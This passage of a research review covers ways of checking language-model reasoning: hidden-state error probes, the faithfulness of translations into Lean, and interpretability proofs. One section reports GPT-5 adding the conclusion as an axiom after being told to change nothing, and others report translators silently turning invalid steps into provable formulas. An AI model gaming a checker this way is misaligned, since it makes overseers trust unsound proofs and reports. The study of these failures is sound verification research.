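### Correcting an error

Zhao and colleagues argue that CRV detects more than a correlate of error, because they used it to correct an error. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98 and 98 + 7 = 105. The equation 7 × 14 = 98 is true, but the step is invalid because the brackets require adding 7 to 14 first.

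CRV flagged this step, and the graph contained a very active multiplication-associated feature in the last layer. Zhao and colleagues went back to just before the error and held this feature at zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct. In a second case, they fixed an error by strengthening a multiplication feature.

This is good evidence that the feature helped cause that particular error. It doesn't show that the feature is a sign of bad reasoning, since arithmetic often requires multiplication, and suppressing the feature would presumably spoil some correct steps. The researchers also knew the right answer when they chose what to change. They present the two cases as a proof of concept and don't report how often such repairs work.

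Yuan and colleagues had less success using their probe's signal to improve answers. Shifting the hidden states away from the direction associated with error improved accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Asking the model to revise solutions that the probe had flagged didn't help. Using the probe to choose among 12 solutions from the 3-billion-parameter model gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer. They also blended hidden states from correct solutions into new attempts, which at one setting reduced accuracy to zero. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The last experiment only weakly supports this, because hidden states from one solution may not fit into another.

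### Finding where a solution went wrong

Other work suggests that it's much easier to tell that a solution is wrong than to tell where it went wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) took wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems and had Qwen3 models continue each one several times from various points. They looked for the first step after which the continuations almost never reached the right answer.

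The main probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 81%. But a classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 77–78%. At the ordinary cutoff, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model also accepted as correct 81% of the solutions ruined by a single step.

Subhnil and colleagues compared probes with a rule that always guesses that the invalid step comes a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. None of ten probes trained to find the step in a 4-billion-parameter model's solutions beat this rule, though an average of several probes did under one of two training setups. The labels were noisy because they came from a small number of continuations, so better labels might give better results.

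Even a perfect locator of this kind wouldn't reliably detect invalid steps, because a continuation counts as successful if it reaches the right answer by an invalid argument. A model can also make an invalid step and recover from it later.

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, tried to find the first wrong step from how the hidden states change from one step to the next. Their best detector needs labels showing which steps are correct before it can score them, so nobody could use it in practice. They trained a second detector to imitate it without the labels. This detector worked on data like its training data but failed on other models and datasets.

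None of these studies repeats the CRV experiments, but Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier on transcoder features to distinguish problems the model couldn't solve from those where it started well and then went wrong. Its AUROC was about 5 percentage points higher than that of the best method that didn't use hidden states. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds an attribution graph for each sentence to find chains of thought that don't accurately describe the model's computation. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses attribution graphs to diagnose known failures. In one mathematics problem, the wrong token came mostly from internal biases, especially the influence of a marker at the start of the text, and hardly at all from the reasoning in the prompt.

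### Why a detector still needs a checker

Subhnil and colleagues cite CRV as evidence that attribution graphs can show whether a step is valid. This seems to overstate what CRV does. It estimates how closely a step's graph resembles the graphs of steps already labelled wrong, so the labels determine what it can learn.

For Boolean and arithmetic problems, the labels came partly from a program that can evaluate the expressions exactly. These labels are fairly trustworthy, but anyone who has the program has little need for the detector. A detector would be more useful for word problems and ordinary arguments, where no such program exists, but their labels come from another language model. When people reviewed a sample of that model's labels on the Boolean and arithmetic steps, they agreed with 84.1% of them. Most steps are correct, so any two labelers would often agree by chance. On a scale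 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the people and the model was only 0.26, compared with 0.42 among the people themselves.

Ni and colleagues found that a model can label its own reasoning steps if it is given the correct final answer, and that a probe trained on those labels is about as good as one trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels. Self-labeling takes few resources, but a model that mistakes a fallacy for a valid inference will label it as correct, and the probe will learn to accept it.

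The hidden states might not differ in such a case anyway. Suppose a model has learned to infer that Hattie has moral courage from the fact that she stands up for her principles. It may process this fallacy as smoothly as the valid inference in the other direction. Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge that if an error leaves hidden states that look like those of correct reasoning, no detector based only on their geometry can be guaranteed to find it.

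A detector could still help decide which steps to check first. On arithmetic, checking the 38% of steps that CRV flags would find 95% of the errors. CRV itself takes too much computation for this, as Zhao and colleagues say, but a probe might not. Somebody would still have to check the flagged steps by other means, because a detector's score provides neither a counterexample to an invalid step nor a proof of a valid one.

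## Does the formal statement mean what the sentence meant?

Unlike a detector, a proof checker or solver can supply a proof or counterexample, but only for a formula. In most systems that check a model's reasoning formally, a language model writes that formula and may mistranslate the sentence. This risk is the most serious objection to checking finished arguments, and it applies equally to procedures that use a solver to do the inference.

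### Three ways a translation can fail

Cornish and colleagues distinguish three failures:

- In *error induction*, a valid step becomes a false formula. In one problem, a, b and c are the three solutions of x³ + 3x − 1 = 0, and the step concludes that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3. A translator called Herald kept the fact that abc = 1 but left out the equation. The numbers 1, −1 and −1 also have a product of 1, but their cubes add up to −1, so the formula is false.
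- In *silent correction*, an invalid step becomes a true formula. Given the claim that 2 × 54 = 118, a translator called StepFun wrote 2 × 54 = 108.
- In *semantic drift*, the formula has the right truth value but the wrong meaning. Suppose a translator turned the correct conclusion "the line segment is 13 units long" into 13 = 13. The formula would be true, but it would have nothing to do with the line segment.

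Error induction causes a false alarm, which somebody may investigate. Silent correction is more dangerous, because the checker accepts a bad step and nobody has a reason to recheck it.

### How often translators repair broken steps

FaithformBench measures the first two failures. Cornish and colleagues began with 1,179 solutions to mathematics problems in which human experts had found no errors. GPT-5.2 split these into steps, and 12,784 remained after those that only introduce notation were removed. GPT-5.2 then wrote a subtly broken version of each remaining step. Three language models judged 97.8% of the broken versions to be wrong. People who checked a sample of 219 agreed with GPT-5.2's judgement on 95.9%.

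Eight systems translated both versions of every step into Lean. Four were small models specially trained for translation (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun), and four were general models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus). A DeepSeek prover then tried to prove each formula and its negation.

If the prover refutes the translation of a valid step, the translator has introduced an error. If it proves the translation of a broken step, the translator has silently corrected it. Let FNR be the share of valid steps with a refuted translation, FPR the share of broken steps with a proved translation, and AFFR the share of all inputs for which the system produces no well-formed formula. Then the share of unfaithful translations is at least

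$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{FNR} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{AFFR}$$

As a made-up example, suppose a system is given 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 inputs. The prover refutes 50 translations of valid steps (FNR = 5%) and proves 300 translations of broken ones (FPR = 30%). The system produces nothing usable for 200 inputs (AFFR = 10%). The lower bound is 2.5% + 15% + 10% = 27.5%, which is 550 of the 2,000 inputs.

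The true share may be higher, because the prover can neither prove nor disprove some formulas, and the test doesn't measure whether a formula keeps the meaning of the original sentence. For example, a translator that wrote 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one would score 0%, the best possible result.

The score also treats all failures alike, which misleads anyone checking reasoning because silent corrections, unlike missing formulas, are invisible. Goedel had the best overall score of the specialised translators, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three hardest of the four datasets. It scored best because it produced fewer false or malformed formulas.

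In some of these cases, the translation makes a false step provable without correcting it. In one problem, x is a real number with 3ˣ = 5, and the broken step concludes that 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and any conclusion follows from it, including the false one. When Kimina translated the original step, with 45 in place of 51, it correctly made x a real number.

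Other broken steps became provable in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had to translate the claim that a customer's change equals the amount paid *plus* the total cost. It included this equation as a premise, so the conclusion followed trivially.
- GPT-5.2 turned the false claim that a line segment is 12 units long into 12 = 12.
- Qwen Plus translated a wrong factorisation, 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)), with n as a natural number. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so both sides are 0 and the equation is true.

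Among the specialised translators, those that best preserved valid steps also silently corrected the most invalid ones. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean. Part of the reason may be that a system that often produces no formula has fewer chances to correct anything. That can't be the whole explanation, because the general models usually produced a formula and still made fewer silent corrections. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored better overall than Goedel on every dataset. The prompt may have helped the general models, since it told them not to correct mistakes and showed them examples of false claims translated literally.

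### When the model that translates also has to prove

Requiring a model to produce an accepted proof can bias it toward a convenient translation. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether this happens with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each model wrote the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then tried to prove the theorem or its negation.

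In the first experiments, the models did all this in one pass. Kim and colleagues sometimes told them which answer to prove, and ran each problem in both directions. In the version most likely to encourage gaming, they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. They found no systematic gaming. The models often reported failure instead of forcing a proof. When they were free to choose an answer, their "true" and "false" answers were right 94–98% of the time.

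Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 examine 124 wrong answers from these experiments, and it judged 95 of the translations faithful. The unfaithful share was 35% with the hint and 16% without it, but these are only 17 and 12 cases. The judge also missed some errors, such as when DeepSeek-R1 translated a conclusion about a design *by* Max as one about a design that Max adores. There may be other cases like it.

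The second set of experiments separated translation from proof. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then received them back with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts (three runs of each problem). In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. In others, it added common knowledge, invented facts or contradictions. It tended to do this after failed attempts at a proof. The design may have encouraged these additions, because the model couldn't go back and fix a bad translation.

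DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms at the second stage. Its errors were in the translation, where they are harder to catch. One problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The argument needs an unstated rule that whoever won the most medals in the host city won the most at the Games held there. The two models dealt with the gap differently:

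- GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't derive the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "Uncertain", even though Lean had accepted the proof.
- DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its chain of thought acknowledged that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". It answered "True", which is the right answer.

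A program can catch the axiom GPT-5 added by comparing the axioms before and after the proof. It needs the earlier list because every premise in these problems is an axiom, so an extra one doesn't stand out. The comparison can't catch DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, because nothing changed between the stages. The model judge also missed the mistranslation, and a test of final answers would miss it too.

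### Formulas that compile but mean something else

Before Lean checks a proof, it checks that the statement is well-formed, or *compiles*. Developers often use compilation as a test of translation quality, but it greatly overstates how many translations are faithful. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. Their translator was an agent based on GPT-5.2, with a drafting tool, a search tool and feedback from Lean. Of its translations, 198 (87.2%) compiled, but only 131 (57.7%) also received at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness from both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

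Part of this gap arises because the models' test rejected some faithful translations. Three human reviewers examined the 67 translations that had compiled but failed the test. By majority, they found errors in 54 and judged the other 13 faithful. Counting those 13 as successes would raise the agent's score to about 63%.

One of the errors involved the theorem that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each one. The textbook version relies on the unstated assumption that the matrices have inverses. Lean's mathematical library assigns an "inverse" to every matrix and uses the zero matrix when there is no real one, a convention that few readers would know. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions in the translation but doesn't contain the identity matrix, so the translated theorem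 is false.

Feedback from Lean accounted for much of the gap. Without any tools, 54 of GPT-5.2's translations compiled and 45 passed the faithfulness test. With feedback alone, 203 compiled and 127 passed. Feedback nearly tripled the number of translations that passed, but it also raised the number that compiled and failed the test from 9 to 76. A model that revises a translation until it compiles may remove the errors by changing the theorem.

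In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both without tools. About 95% of their translations compiled, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the statements for each model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejected translations and found translation errors in only 4. They attributed 32 rejections to mistakes by the judge, 11 to flaws in the textbook statements, and 7 to one or both of these. In one case, GPT-5.2 had scored two almost identical translations 10 and 2.

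The review is not independent, since Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and in an earlier test the model missed about one in six of the errors that people had found. But the result is what one would expect when translators improve and the judge doesn't. As with CRV's false alarms, the rarer the errors are, the larger the share of rejections that are mistaken. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct, but that falls to 8% if only 1% are unfaithful.

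The newest models therefore seem to translate most textbook statements faithfully, though they may have seen these textbooks in training. This is weak evidence about how they would translate invalid steps, because almost all the textbook statements are true, and a model that silently corrects errors would still translate them well.

### Translating the formula back

Solvers can compare only formulas, so every remedy depends at some point on a model or a person reading the English sentence. The remedies differ in how difficult that reading is and which mistakes it can miss.

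*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a round-trip check. A model translates a sentence into a formula, translates the formula back into English without seeing the original sentence, and translates that English into a second formula. Z3 checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model decides which of the three translations went wrong and repairs it.

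Amrollahi and colleagues tried this on 227 rules from Texas law, 150 about traffic and 77 about hunting, fishing and wildlife, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the area of law. After repair, 79–86% passed. To test whether passing showed that a rule had kept its meaning, they used a small language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. They counted a rule as having drifted if this model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory. After repair, the rules that still failed had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as those that passed. Across all the repair methods they tried, about 16% of the passing rules had still drifted.

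A round-trip check can miss a mistake that the model makes in its first translation. Suppose a rule forbids hunting deer at night without a permit, and the first formula leaves out "at night". The back-translation will leave it out too, and so will the second formula. The two formulas will match, so the rule will pass the check.

A failure isn't strong evidence of a bad translation either, because the meaning may have changed when the formula was translated back. One of the researchers read 25 of the formulas without knowing which had passed, judged 13 of the 14 passing formulas and 8 of the 11 failing ones faithful, and found only minor faults in the rest. The sample is small, but it suggests that most failures were false alarms.

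The repairs also depend on a model to diagnose what went wrong. GPT-5.2 attributed the error to the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for the traffic rules and 97% for the wildlife rules, mostly because the prompt told it to check that translation first. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the final pass rate rose from 83% to 91% for the traffic rules and from 79% to 95% for the wildlife rules.

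*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) stops after the back-translation and has a second model compare it with the original requirement. It focuses mainly on software. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list, but the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A verifier will prove that a program meets this specification even if it always returns an empty list. A model that had read the word "sort" might assume that the specification covers everything sorting involves, so the model that writes the back-translation never sees the requirement. Selection-Inference similarly hides the question from the inference module.

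Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four formal languages. They scored it by averaging the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. Claimcheck scored 88–93%, 4 to 6 points better than a single model given both texts and the same guidance. But on Lean, the improvement came entirely from accepting more faithful statements. The share of unfaithful statements rejected fell from 95.9% to 88.4%, and catching those matters more in a safeguard. When the judge also saw the formal statement, the advantage shrank with stronger judges and nearly vanished with the strongest. Back-translation may therefore mostly help weaker judges. In either case, a language model decides by comparing two English texts.

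### Testing what follows from the formula

One can find the fault in the sorting specification without translating it back. If the input is 3, 1, 2, a correct specification implies that the output is 1, 2, 3. This one doesn't, so it is too weak. One can also check whether a specification is too strong by taking a claim that should be enough to establish the requirement and seeing whether it establishes the formula.

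*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) automates this for mathematics. A language model writes test statements that should or shouldn't follow from the English sentence, other software translates them into Lean, and a prover compares them with the candidate formula. The model is given both the original sentence and a deliberately altered version, for example one with a missing hypothesis, and writes statements that would distinguish the two. On 2,183 pairs of sentences and Lean statements, the method caught 89.6% of unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful ones. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3% of the unfaithful ones.

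These results are good, but the method has a logical problem when applied to theorems. Mohammad and Sheikh count a formula as faithful if one can prove it equivalent to an acceptable translation. Any two theorems are equivalent, because each is provable and so follows from anything. By this definition, 2 + 2 = 4 would be a faithful translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. The tests can expose a mistranslation that is false, but even with an ideal prover, they couldn't distinguish the intended theorem from another theorem. The problem doesn't arise for the sorting specification or the Texas rules, since neither is a theorem.

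The method also depends on the tests being correct. A model has to understand the English sentence well enough to know what follows from it, and each test needs its own faithful translation. If the model misreads the sentence, it may write tests that a wrong formula passes. Still, a test like "3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3" is much easier to get right than a full specification, and a person can check it at a glance.

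### Comparing part by part

A judge who gives only an overall verdict may overlook a missing condition. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, instead ask the judge to link each phrase of the English to the part of the Lean statement that expresses it, and to label whether the two match. If a condition has no counterpart, the judge links it to nothing. Four experts annotated 460 translations this way, producing 4,982 links.

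The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, was good at telling whether a translation had any defect: its accuracies on faithful and unfaithful translations averaged 93.1%. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. It usually missed a defect because it had not linked the relevant parts, rather than because it had misjudged them.

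One defect is enough to reject a translation, so the 93.1% matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a proof. The missed defects matter if somebody repairs the translation, because they may fix the one listed fault and then trust a formula that still has others.

Feng and colleagues also removed the surrounding text from some items, so that the correct verdict depended on an assumption missing from the prompt. GPT-6 Astra detected this in only 28.2% of 85 cases. Given the missing text, it judged both possible readings correctly in 96.9% of the same cases. So it can evaluate either reading, but it usually adopts one without detecting the ambiguity. This is a serious weakness in any checker that translates sentences one at a time, like the one Amrollahi and colleagues use for legal rules that may refer to each other.

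### Having a person read the statement

The remaining option is for a person to read the formal statement and leave the proof to the checker. A statement may take up a few lines when its proof takes up thousands, so reading the statement is a much better use of an expert's time. A person is also less likely than a second language model to miss the same translation errors as the first one.

People also misjudge whether a formal statement is faithful to the original. Pairs of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers agreed on 76–91% of a sample of translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, but on only 70–75% of translations that a model judge had rejected. Three reviewers gave the faulty matrix theorem scores of 10, 5 and 2. The majority accepted at least three translations that Lean later showed to be unfaithful, including one that omitted the condition a ≤ b, without which the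 statement is false.

Even published translations contain such errors. Feng and colleagues describe a textbook theorem that applies to vector spaces over both the real and the complex numbers. The version in ProofNet, an expert-curated collection of Lean statements, covered only the complex numbers until a later group of experts corrected it. The theorem doesn't mention either kind of number, because the textbook explains its notation elsewhere, so a reviewer needs the context as well as the sentence. A tool such as Lean can help by looking for a counterexample to the formula, as with the zero matrix, but only when the mistranslation has made the formula false.

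How much of the translation a person has to check depends on what they want to know. They only have to check the premises and the conclusion if they want to know whether one follows from the other. Finding out whether the model's own argument is valid requires checking the translation of every step, and for an argument in plain English, that could easily take longer than checking the argument itself.

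## Can an account of a model's mechanism be proved right?

If we knew that a model reasoned validly, we wouldn't have to check its arguments one by one by translating them into logic. To learn this by reverse-engineering the model, researchers have to find a plausible algorithm and then show that the network runs it, or at least produces the same output, on every input that matters.

### What patching leaves open

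Patching and ablation experiments cover a sample of prompts and usually report an average. If a circuit preserves 94% of a model's performance, the missing 6% may be spread over all the prompts or come from a few that the model handles in some other way.

A circuit can also score well on average when the model uses two different mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sums such as "10 + 50 =" and questions about which object is in which box. They scored each circuit on how much of the model's preference for the right answer it reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it. The circuit they found using sums alone scored 0.92 on sums but −0.17 on boxes, so the model evidently uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet a single circuit found using an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70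 on boxes. Someone who had only the mixed data might have concluded that the model uses one mechanism for both.

A circuit found on one version of a task can also fail on another version of the same task. Rai, Geva and Yao wrote several versions of each task and compared 136 pairs of versions. Each version's circuit also worked on the other in only 43 pairs. A Qwen circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

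Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, looked for a circuit that always gives the right answer. The model was about the size of GPT-2 small, and the task was to choose a square or curly closing bracket to match the opening one. The first circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A circuit selected on 512 prompts was right on 255 of 256 new ones. The last circuit was right on all 512 new prompts, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly narrowed down which parts of the model perform the task.

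### Several explanations can fit one network

Even testing every input might not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could try every possible circuit inside it, and they found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 different interpretations each.

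To see how one circuit can have so many interpretations, consider a made-up neuron with these activations:

| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If we count anything above 0.3 as "on", the neuron computes "or", but if we raise the threshold to 0.7, it computes "and". Either choice restricts how we can interpret later neurons, but many consistent combinations remain.

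Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether. The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding more than four gates didn't clearly reduce it further.

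One possible reply they discuss is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This seems right for someone who only wants to trust the output and has an explanation that covers every input. But two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on the next one. Non-uniqueness is also a problem for Shanahan's criterion, which is about the causal structure of the process. If one reading of a network has the structure of a valid inference and an equally good reading doesn't, the evidence hasn't settled whether the process is faithful to logic.

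Another reply is to require an explanation to do more, for example to account for all of the network's activity instead of a chosen part. Preferring the smallest circuit wasn't enough to single out one explanation in these experiments. The problem may also occur only in toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that possibility, but they think someone would have to show why the problem goes away at larger scales.

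### Flexible mappings can fit almost anything

Many researchers use a stricter standard called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a way to avoid "just-so" stories about networks. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as the corresponding change inside the network. To test this, researchers take the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the variable, copy its value from one prompt's run into another's, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of tests in which it does is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

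A variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a reversible function φ that converts a hidden state into new coordinates, a few of which are supposed to hold the variable. If h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states for the two prompts, the altered state is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_1), \phi(h_2))\big)$$

where "swap" replaces those few coordinates of the first state with the ones from the second.

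Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves the task. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Roughly, the hidden state still contains the whole input, so φ can compute the variable itself and then pick a new hidden state that produces the predicted output. Researchers who used such a map would be crediting the network with computation that φ did.

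Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using prompts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". They tested an algorithm that first determines the order in which the names occur, then uses that order to choose a name. With a flexible map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with language models whose weights were still random and which couldn't do the task.

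One reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the alignment failed, so this test would have exposed the false result. Another is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the hidden state but can't do complicated computations on it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues studied, the linear alignment improved roughly in step with the model's performance, as one would hope.

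Restricting the map to a linear one makes a false alignment less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps link unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

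### Starting from a logical specification

Researchers can reduce the danger of a just-so story by fixing the algorithm in advance and including wrong algorithms as controls. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, did this for the task of adding 1 to a binary number. If the input bits are b₁ to bₙ, the logical specification for output bit k is

$$y_k = b_k \oplus (b_{k+1} \wedge \dots \wedge b_n)$$

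where ∧ means "and" and ⊕ means XOR. In other words, a bit flips if every bit to its right is 1. The last bit always flips, so 1011 becomes 1100.

Earlier theoretical work had shown that a two-layer transformer can carry out this specification, but a trained one might have learned something else. Lu and colleagues converted the specification into a causal model with three variables: the bit copied from the input, the carry, and the output. They used linear maps to look for each variable in a trained transformer. The interchange intervention accuracies were 98%, 96% and 97%, compared with 50% for guessing. Incorrect specifications scored no better than guessing, so the maps were evidently not flexible enough to fit an arbitrary specification.

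This is good evidence that the transformer learned the specified algorithm. It isn't a proof, because the interventions are a sample and a few per cent of them gave the wrong result.

### Axioms for an interpretation

Interchange intervention accuracy compares final outputs, so an interpretation could pass that test and still be wrong about the intermediate steps. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) therefore states axioms that cover those steps too.

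They divide the network into components and write the interpretation as a program with the same number of steps. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the activations after component i into the program's symbols, and another function translates symbols back into activations. Each of these must hold for all but a small share ε of inputs:

- The first i steps of the program give the same symbols as the first i components of the network.
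- Each step of the program, given the translated output of the previous component, gives the same symbols as the corresponding component.
- Replacing the first i components with the first i steps of the program doesn't change the network's output.
- Replacing any single component with its step doesn't change the output.

If $t_{1..i}$ is the first i components and $h_{1..i}$ the first i steps, the first axiom is

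$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(t_{1..i}(x)) = h_{1..i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Testing the steps separately isn't enough, because their errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 10%.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that they had trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which joins two statements or their negations with "or". The question is whether all the clauses can be true together. For example:

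- A or B
- not A or B
- not B or C
- not B or not C

The first two clauses require B to be true, since A is either true or false. The third then requires C, and the fourth rules it out, so the list is unsatisfiable. A solver checks an argument with the same kind of test. The last clause is the negation of "B and C", so "B and C" follows from the first three clauses.

Each problem given to the transformer had ten clauses and up to five variables. According to the interpretation, the first block turns the text into a representation of the clauses, and the second block tests different true-or-false assignments to the variables. Five variables allow only 32 combinations, so a small network can do this. The method is legitimate because a list of clauses is unsatisfiable exactly when every combination fails.

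2-SAT is the closest to deduction of all the tasks in this work. But Palumbo and colleagues check the axioms by counting violations in a sample of problems and calculating a confidence interval for ε. The result supports the interpretation for problems like those in the sample, though the network may do something else on a small share of them. They also say the axioms are necessary but may not be sufficient.

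### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved something about every possible input. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. With 64 choices for each of four positions, there are

$$64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

possible inputs. One can prove how accurate such a model is by running it on all of them, without understanding it at all. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, or 141 trillion. Sequences of ten numbers would be hopeless, since there are more than a quintillion of them.

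The researchers therefore worked out how the models find the largest number. The single attention head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. They used this to write shorter proofs:

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the model's paths and check fewer sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
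| Also use the detailed account of the attention head | 2 million | 70.2% |

The 34-million-operation proof only has to cover sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 20, for example, the attention head averages the numbers' contributions, so 12 and 7 together can't interfere with the right answer more than the worse of the two would alone. If the model is right on sequences such as 12, 40, 12, 20 and 7, 40, 7, 20, it must also be right on the original. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, ways to choose the three numbers, and running every input would take about 4 million times as much computation as the proof.

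The proof assumes that the unexplained parts of the model do as much damage as possible, whereas a patching experiment replaces them with an average. A bad explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity. This approach also partly answers the identifiability objection, because if several explanations fit the network, any that leads to a good bound will do.

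The worst case is often far worse than what actually happens. On average, the models get about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong, but the 95.3% bound leaves about 787,000 inputs without a guarantee. The parts of the network that look like noise each have a small effect, and in practice these effects mostly don't reinforce each other. Someone writing a proof without knowing why has to assume that they do. Gross and colleagues found that for one calculation in the attention head, this assumption made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the guarantee was worthless. Their models have one layer with one attention head and no MLPs, and they expect the same difficulty across the layers of deeper networks.

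### Giving the circuit to a solver

Somani instead translates a circuit into formulas and uses a solver to search a stated set of inputs for one on which the circuit's output differs from that of a short reference program. If the solver proves there is none, the circuit matches the program on every input in the set. This worked for a model with about 8,000 parameters on two tasks, choosing a closing quotation mark and choosing a closing bracket, each with 128 possible inputs. The solver also proved that small disturbances to the circuit's final hidden state wouldn't change its choice.

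A solver can find errors that testing on a sample misses. In another of Somani's experiments, a program meant to describe a quotation-mark circuit agreed with the circuit on every example in the dataset, but the solver found an input on which they differed. Given a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, the program output a double closing mark and the circuit output a single one.

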